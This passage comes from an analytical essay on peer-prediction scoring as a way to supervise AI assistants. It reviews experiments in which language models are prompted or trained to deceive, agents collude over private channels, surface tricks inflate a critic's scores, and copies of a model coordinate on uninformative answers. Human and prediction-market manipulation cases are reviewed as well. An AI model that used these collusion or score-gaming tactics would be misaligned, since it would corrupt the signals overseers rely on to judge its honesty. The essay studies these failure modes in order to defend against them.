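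The undamaged model answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows accuracy after different amounts of deceptive training and after 6,400 steps of repair.

| Deceptive training | Accuracy when damaged | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

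The repair worked better than training on ratings from a model judge that graded each answer from 1 to 10, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, but the conditions were favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, so the deceptive one was usually the odd one out. The researchers also fixed the pairs before training, so the model could not discover answers that exploit the expert's weaknesses. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo some damage but does not show that it makes a normal model more truthful.

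### Why a weaker expert might do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores reveal which participants are deceptive. In each test, all the participants were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. The researchers prompted some copies to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

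The scores separated honest from deceptive participants better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Ratings from a model judge became less accurate as the size gap grew, and were worse than random guessing against deceptive participants 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

The researchers explain this with a courtroom analogy. The expert is a juror who must predict a defendant's answer, and the source is an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out the answer alone, so the informant's testimony hardly matters. A weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm.

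Suppose there are four possible answers. An expert that already gives the target's answer a probability of 80% can improve its logarithmic score by at most 0.22 after reading the source. An expert that can only guess starts at 25% and can improve by up to 1.39. Scores can therefore differ much more with the second expert.

The explanation is plausible, but a juror who can't solve the problem can't check the testimony either. It can learn only which testimony tends to go with which answers, and that favours honesty only if enough of the defendants are honest. Some of the difference may also come from model family rather than size, because the two smallest experts were SmolLM models and the larger ones in this comparison were Qwen models.

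A larger expert can still be useful. In another test, an expert with 7 billion parameters tended to rank Llama models with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters in the right order. Qiu and colleagues sensibly suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, but this means the method still needs some trusted labels.

The subject matters as well. The next table gives the correlation between models' average peer prediction scores and their accuracy.

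| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

One possible reason is that a correct derivation in mathematics helps predict many of the steps that other participants will write, whereas on a general-knowledge question, a popular misconception may predict others' answers as well as the truth does. The method did worst in subjects such as the humanities, where a judge might most want an alternative to an answer key.

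### When half the pool is deceptive

The theorem behind the method covers the case where only one participant deviates. To see what happens when several deviate, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows whether the deceptive participants or the others earned more.

| Deceptive participants | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 360 million parameters |
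|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest | Honest |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive | Honest |
| 3 of 4 | Deceptive | Mixed results |

With the larger expert, deception earned higher scores than honesty once half the pool was deceptive. With the smaller expert, honesty still scored higher at that point, and neither strategy scored consistently higher when three of the four participants were deceptive. The researchers also compared each participant's score with the score it would have earned if it alone had switched to deception. By that measure, honesty scored higher overall in all three pools with the smaller expert.

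The second comparison is the right one for an assistant deciding whether to deviate by itself. A group that deviates together faces a different choice, and these tests provide little evidence about it because the deceptive copies followed the same prompt but did not agree on what to say. On a question with four options, two liars who each pick a wrong answer at random will match only a third of the time. If they agreed on a wrong answer beforehand, they would always match and could support it with similar arguments.

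The deceptive models in these experiments were mostly prompted to deceive. One test instead used MisleadLM, a model that learned to deceive through RLHF, alongside participants from different model families. Weaker experts were again better at identifying the deceptive model, so the result depends less on one prompt. However, MisleadLM had not learned to beat peer prediction, and none of the participants had trained together to raise a joint score.

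In slides about the project, Qiu and colleagues propose large and diverse groups as a defence against collusion, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They leave to future work both making the method collusion-proof and training the expert together with the participants. Larger pools made deceptive participants easier to identify in their tests, but a pool's diversity is harder to guarantee than its size.

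### Paying models to grade answers

Peer Elicitation Games, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces free-form predictions with labels of "correct" or "incorrect". A generator model answers a question, and three discriminator models each label the answer. The discriminators' reward is the product of determinants described earlier, which compares the labels of two discriminators over two sets of questions.

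The method adjusts only the probabilities that each discriminator gives to the labels, not the models' weights. It shifts probability towards labels that earn higher rewards. The researchers repeated this ten times on batches of eight questions, then took a majority vote.

All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table compares the final vote with the strongest of four other ways of combining the same models, and with the best discriminator before the game.

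| Test | Strongest other method | Best single discriminator | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gains over the other methods, which reached about 11 points on MMLU. The best single discriminator scores higher than those methods in three of the four tests, and compared with it, the gain is 8 points on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Easy. On GPQA, all the figures are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so an improvement there means little.

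Much of the average improvement came from the weaker discriminators catching up with the stronger one. On MMLU, they rose from 42% and 46% to about 69%, close to the stronger model's 68%. Catching up is useful if the strongest model is usually right. A mistake that all the models share would be harder to remove, because no model's labels would contradict it.

The proof assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues argue that this follows naturally from running the models separately, but models that learned the same misconception will make related errors even when run separately. One discriminator was the same model as the generator, and another was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the generator's family. The proof of convergence also assumes that the discriminators start near an honest strategy and stay there. The main experiments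 included no deceptive or colluding models.

### Recognising a common source

Robertson and Koyejo tested a wider range of manipulations. Their critic, GPT-4o mini, reads two responses and judges whether they came from the same source, such as the same news article. It doesn't have to say which is better. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs rejected − 1.

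A critic that recognises 90% of the first kind and rejects 80% of the second gives a score of 0.7, while one that always says "same source" gives zero.

The tasks were two kinds of translation, seven kinds of summary and reviews of scientific papers. For each of these ten tasks, GPT-4o mini wrote responses under about 30 prompts. Some were instructions to work faithfully or in a different style, and others were instructions to distort the work or make minimal effort.

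The researchers then checked how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response. Random scoring would achieve 50%. The same-source score achieved 70–77% in the translation and summary domains, but only 54% for paper reviews. It averaged 73% over the ten domains, compared with 66% for ratings by the same model with access to the source.

Four attacks changed the surface of summaries of Reddit posts by altering capital letters, adding formatting tags, padding the text or inserting short codes. The same-source score still ranked pairs correctly 71–76% of the time, compared with 54–67% for the model judge with the source and 46–51% without it. However, all four attacks raised the average same-source score by 0.03 to 0.11, even though they added nothing useful. The largest rise came from codes derived from the context, which may have helped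 the critic match responses without using their content.

Scores for particular kinds of response show the same weakness. The judge in this table did not see the source.

| Response | Same-source score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| News summary by a person | 0.636 | 0.117 |
| Faithful summary by the model | 0.702 | 0.832 |
| Summary with an invented conspiracy theory | 0.623 | 0.777 |
| Summary with altered facts | 0.371 | 0.672 |
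| Paper review by a person | 0.818 | 0.383 |
| Faithful review by the model | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Review with falsified results | 0.893 | 0.750 |
| Low-effort review by the model | 0.894 | 0.777 |

The same-source score correctly rated summaries with altered facts far below faithful ones, and it was much fairer to human summaries than the judge was. But it gave an invented conspiracy theory almost the same score as a human summary, and it ranked falsified and low-effort reviews above human ones, possibly because the human reviews had less in common with the model-written reviews around them.

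Robertson and Koyejo did not test an agent that deliberately maximises overlap, for example by including every detail of the source, useful or not. Training several assistants on the score would give them an incentive to do this.

### Ten traders worth fewer than two

Researchers can measure how independent models' errors are when the answers are known. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B trade under a logarithmic market scoring rule. In each market, the copies traded on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

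The correlation between two honest traders' errors, ρ, was 0.696. It would be 0 if their errors were independent and 1 if they always failed on the same questions. The formula that Srinivasan and colleagues use for experts with overlapping evidence then gives the effective number of independent forecasters among ten traders:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.696) = 10 / 7.264 = 1.38.

Adding more copies barely helps, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.44. In the experiments, markets with 5 to 40 traders were right 66–70% of the time, about the same as one copy answering alone (70.2%). If ten forecasters were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time.

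The formula describes how errors average out, and Begin and colleagues did not derive it from how market prices move. It is still a useful warning against treating the number of copies as a measure of the evidence they provide.

Using models from different developers helped, but only to a limited extent. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more traders can't raise that number above 2.5.

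To find the cause, the researchers compared models before and after DPO, the method Qiu and colleagues used for their repair. The last column shows the formula's result for ten copies.

| Model | Error correlation | Accuracy | Effective forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
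| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% | 3.8 → 1.5 |

The individual models became more accurate, but their copies' errors became more alike. The Tulu results are more convincing than the Princeton figures, which exaggerate the change because a model close to guessing makes scattered errors.

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The before-and-after tests compare copies of one model, so they show that DPO makes a model repeat its own answers more consistently, not that it makes models from different developers share more errors. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. TruthfulQA may inflate all the correlations, since its questions target mistakes that models pick up from the same kinds of text.

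Begin and colleagues also mixed in malicious traders, which were instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. With one malicious trader in ten, the market was right 67.6% of the time, and a debate among the same kinds of agents was right 74.0% of the time. With nine in ten, the market did better, at 59.6% compared with 44.0% for debate. The malicious traders followed a fixed betting rule and did not learn to manipulate the price.

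### Collusion without intent

Correlated errors can distort peer prediction in the same way as collusion. In the earlier example, the reviewers each judge 80% of research plans correctly, and half of the plans are promising. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of plans, and correlated agreement gives each a score of 0.18. If two reviewers are copies of one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.70, they agree on 90.4% of plans and each score 0.404 when paired with each other, although neither is more accurate. When one copy is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 76% of the time.

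A third reviewer who is always right would agree with each copy on 80% of plans and earn 0.30. Each copy would earn 0.35, averaged over its two partners, so training on these scores would favour answering like the copies rather than like the perfect reviewer. This would happen even if all three reported honestly and none knew that the others existed.

A mistake that two models each learned in training is different from coordination between them. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel and found that most of the models tested showed some collusion without being prompted to collude, though agents often planned it in text and then did not act on it. Cutting off private channels or reading the messages could help against such coordination, but neither would reveal a shared mistake from training.

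Developers can reduce the correlation by varying the reviewers. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Varying the randomness of the copies' answers had a similar effect on the correlation but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Even models from different developers, with a correlation of 0.40, still share a lot of error. Training assistants on peer scores with DPO could make the problem worse by making copies of each assistant agree more often, whether they are right or wrong.

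## Evidence on manipulation by people

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on peer prediction in 2014, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Trick or Treat* reports that many participants worked out within about five minutes that agreement pays. Copies of one language model may not have to work this out, because they can end up agreeing on uninformative reports without trying to.

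### A Halloween game

Players took the part of children who each receive one sweet from the same house. Every house gives out M&M's and gummy bears, but half of the houses give out M&M's 20% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays them according to their answers. The instructions told players that the clown couldn't check their answers and that they could claim either sweet.

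In the peer prediction games, the same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Everyone received $1.00 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. 1,988 people played 861 games under five payment rules.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | What happened |
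|---|---|---|---|
| Match another player, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | Everyone claimed M&M's by the end of about 46% of games |
| Match another player, both sweets pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games |
| Four players, unanimity is unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
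| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. At most 5% of these games ended with everyone honest. Players earned $1.13 per round on average, more than they would have earned by being honest. When both sweets paid the same, players took advantage of gummy bears being slightly more common, and some explained afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on them.

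The two four-player rules follow the collusion-resistant approach of Jurca and Faltings. They largely prevented unanimous claims, and fewer than 5% of games under the first four-player rule reached the harder pact, in which three players always claim one sweet and the fourth always claims the other. But removing the bad equilibria was not enough to lead players to the truthful one. Only 16–20% of players told the truth throughout, and more than half chose almost at random under the first four-player rule.

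Flat pay did much better, although the comparison has two weaknesses. Players on flat pay were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment changed their social situation as well as their pay. Honesty also took no effort, since players only had to report the sweet on their screen. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may be more useful when finding the truth takes effort. They also suggest matching players with new partners every round, which would make it harder for them to learn to collude.

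### Tests in which accuracy takes work

Lehmann describes the evidence that these methods increase truth-telling as "limited and generally weak". Many experiments don't really test the payment formula, because the researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method.

Telling people that the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty can have a large effect on their answers. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people who gave away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. Among people told that the method rewarded honesty, the hypothetical figure was 47%. But the statement might have worked just as well with no formula behind it. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed people their scores without the statement, and participants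 claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This is better evidence that the formula itself has an effect.

Some newer tests made participants work for their information. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had selected. Participants could draw a marble from the selected box, but had to complete an unpaid task for each draw. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of these tasks than those who received flat pay, though fewer than those who bet on the true answer. The extra work made their answers more accurate. In a separate study, though, a very similar mechanism had no effect on honesty.

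Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make ten forecasts. One group earned more for coming close to the forecasts of a team with an excellent record. This group was significantly more accurate than people with no incentive, and statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from people scored against the real outcomes. The test was favourable to this scoring method because participants had good reason to treat the team's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth.

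These results are consistent with the Halloween game. Paying people to predict their peers can make them work harder, but it also gives them a reason not to tell the truth when they would have done so without pay.

The two tests of self-resolving markets that Lehmann reviews are less informative. In one, the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have noticed the difference. The other had only 78 participants, and its self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

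### Pushing a market price

Someone with a stake in a decision may be willing to lose money to distort the market price that guides it. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this kind of manipulation in a laboratory. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount that it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, the experimenters also rewarded certain traders for raising the price. These manipulators did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to deal.

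A manipulator could even make a prediction market more accurate. In the model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), informed traders profit from a manipulator's bad trades, which gives more people a reason to become informed. Greater uncertainty among the other traders about which price the manipulator wants can make prices more accurate on average.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found in a large field experiment that distortions can last much longer than the laboratory result suggests. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* describes their experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. They made each push with a single trade and then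 tracked the market's price.

| Time since the trade | Gap between markets pushed up and down | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The researchers excluded any market in which a push would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, or $2. They also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, but many of the rest were still very quiet, with an average of about 25 cents' worth of trading in the previous day.

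Active markets recovered faster. Those with any trading in the previous day undid 51% of the push within a week, compared with 19% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus undid 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.096).

Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the two groups of markets moved closer together over the following days but still differed on every day measured. The correction seemed faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

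These distortions persisted but did little damage to accuracy. After a week, the average price was still about 3.75 points from where it would otherwise have been. Because the pushes were random, they worsened the expected Brier score by about 0.0375², or 0.0014, far less than the 0.35 gained by finding the bug in the opening example. But a push of this size could change a decision if the price was already close to the level at which someone would act. Rasooly and Rozzi also expect that a determined manipulator could achieve more by trading repeatedly.

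### Why the experiments disagree

The laboratory experiment measured whether manipulation made prices less accurate, while the field experiment measured whether it had any lasting effect on prices. A small manipulation can affect prices for weeks without making them much less accurate. Laboratory studies also rarely include more than a handful of markets, so they could easily miss an effect of a few points.

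The traders' information differed too. In the laboratory, traders could together work out the asset's exact value, so the price had a definite value to return to. Nobody on Manifold could be certain about the outcome of an election or a war. A trader with little evidence may reasonably take a higher price as a sign that somebody else knows something. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a push to the price never faded if traders adopted the market price as their own belief.

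A push to the market price can last even if traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs. In a simulation of 11 cautious traders with equal funds and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%. Trading undid only about 40% of the push, because correcting the price fully would have required the traders to take on more risk than they wanted.

In a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within around 20 minutes, so the results don't differ simply because some come from laboratories and others from the real world. Racetrack bettors were watching the same event and had to act before the race began, whereas hours or days could pass on Manifold before anyone checked a price.

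Manipulation can also do harm without moving the price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which managers used market prices to choose a policy. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and made worse choices, even if nobody was manipulating the market. An overseer who distrusts a useful assistant could similarly lose the benefit of its evidence.

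### When participants vote on the answer

All of these markets depend on someone to declare the right answer. On Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, participants can challenge a proposed result. After two challenges, the decision goes to holders of a separate cryptocurrency called UMA, whose voting power depends on how many tokens they hold.

One dispute in 2026 was over whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. According to The Defiant (2026), $85 million was at stake. The Block reported in *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) that the company sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31 but did not disclose the sale until June 1.

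Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that the sale had met the deadline, while those who had bet on "No" argued that nobody had confirmed it in time. On June 1, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Participants had challenged two "No" results, so the question went to a vote. On June 3, about 98.6% of the voting power supported "No", and Polymarket made that result final.

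One trader reported losing $500,000 and accused Polymarket of leaving the market open for betting on June 1. Another had bought 49,696 "Yes" shares for about $35,000, or roughly 70 cents each. The shares would have paid $1 each if the market had resolved to "Yes", but they became worthless.

A deadline for confirmation is reasonable if traders know about it before they bet, since a market without one might have to wait indefinitely for a company to reveal what it had done. But here the operator clarified the rule after the sale and after traders had placed their bets. The near-unanimous vote doesn't show that the answer was right, because voters may have just followed the operator's note. One losing trader argued that the voters had no choice. Galaxy Research, which analyses cryptocurrency markets, recommended finalizing the criteria when a market opens.

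A disputed resolution would also distort an accuracy reward. Suppose an assistant had correctly worked out that Strategy was selling and raised a judge's probability of "Yes" from 50% to 95%. Under the logarithmic rule, the assistant would earn 0.64 if the question resolved "Yes" and lose 2.30 if it resolved "No". Training on that loss would teach the assistant to predict how the operator would interpret the question.

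In another case, a large token holder seems to have had more influence. *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, a post on the blog Web3 Is Going Just Great, describes a $7 million market in 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. The market resolved to "Yes" although the two sides had not reached an agreement. After a challenge, a large holder of UMA tokens cast many votes for "Yes", and the result stood. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

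Voting power in Polymarket disputes is highly concentrated. According to Outlook Money, nine wallets cast about half of all UMA votes on these disputes over three years. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, as summarised by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. This shows a conflict of interest, but not how often such voters changed an outcome.

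Large token holders may vote for dishonest rulings even though such rulings should make their tokens less valuable. Suppose all the tokens are worth $100 million, and a dishonest ruling would lower their price by 5%. Someone who owned a tenth of them would lose $500,000. If their votes could decide the outcome, they would profit from the dishonest ruling whenever they had a bet that gained them more than that.

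Some voting systems, such as the dispute-resolution service Kleros, pay people to vote with the majority. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that such payments can't rule out equilibria in which jurors vote without making any effort, or vote against the verdict they believe is correct. Peer prediction has the same two equilibria. In their simulations, suitable payments led to correct verdicts when most jurors were well informed. But their model assumes that jurors don't care which side wins, which isn't true of voters who have bet on the result.

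Disputes have become more common. Token holders settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading volume, compared with 79 contracts six months earlier. Some disputes are about the meaning of a single word, and *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports one over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation.

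### Which lessons apply to AI assistants

The Halloween players learned to coordinate in 20 rounds without talking. AI assistants may train for many thousands of rounds, and they can learn from the reward which reports score well. Changing their partners or hiding earlier reports would therefore protect the scores less than it might with people. The four-player rules worked partly because people struggled to decide who should give the answer that differed from the rest. If copies of a model can see their own names or positions, they could learn a rule as simple as "the last reviewer always says low".

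People's honesty under flat pay may not carry over to AI models. A reward that is the same for every report gives a model no training signal, so the model would tend to keep reporting as it already does. If it already reports honestly, adding a peer score might give it an incentive to report dishonestly, as seems to have happened with some of the players.

Other human limits matter less for AI models. Complicated payment formulas confuse people, but training can adjust a model to a formula it couldn't explain. This makes complicated payment rules more practical, but training can also find loopholes that people would never notice.

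The price manipulations on Manifold also lasted partly because traders were short of money and attention. Developers can avoid both shortages by giving assistants as many points as they like and asking one to check every change in the judge's belief. But the checking assistant would correct false moves only if it had evidence of its own. If it treated the judge's latest belief as evidence, it would leave a false move in place, as the simulated traders did.

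An assistant that could edit the tests would have the same incentive as a voter with a bet on Polymarket, so the problem with its votes doesn't depend on human limits. Developers should keep the assistant, and other copies of the same model, out of the decision about what counts as the right answer. They should also settle the criteria before the assistant gives its advice. In the code-review example, they would choose the tests and the time limit in advance, so that nobody could later fail a working program by shortening the limit.
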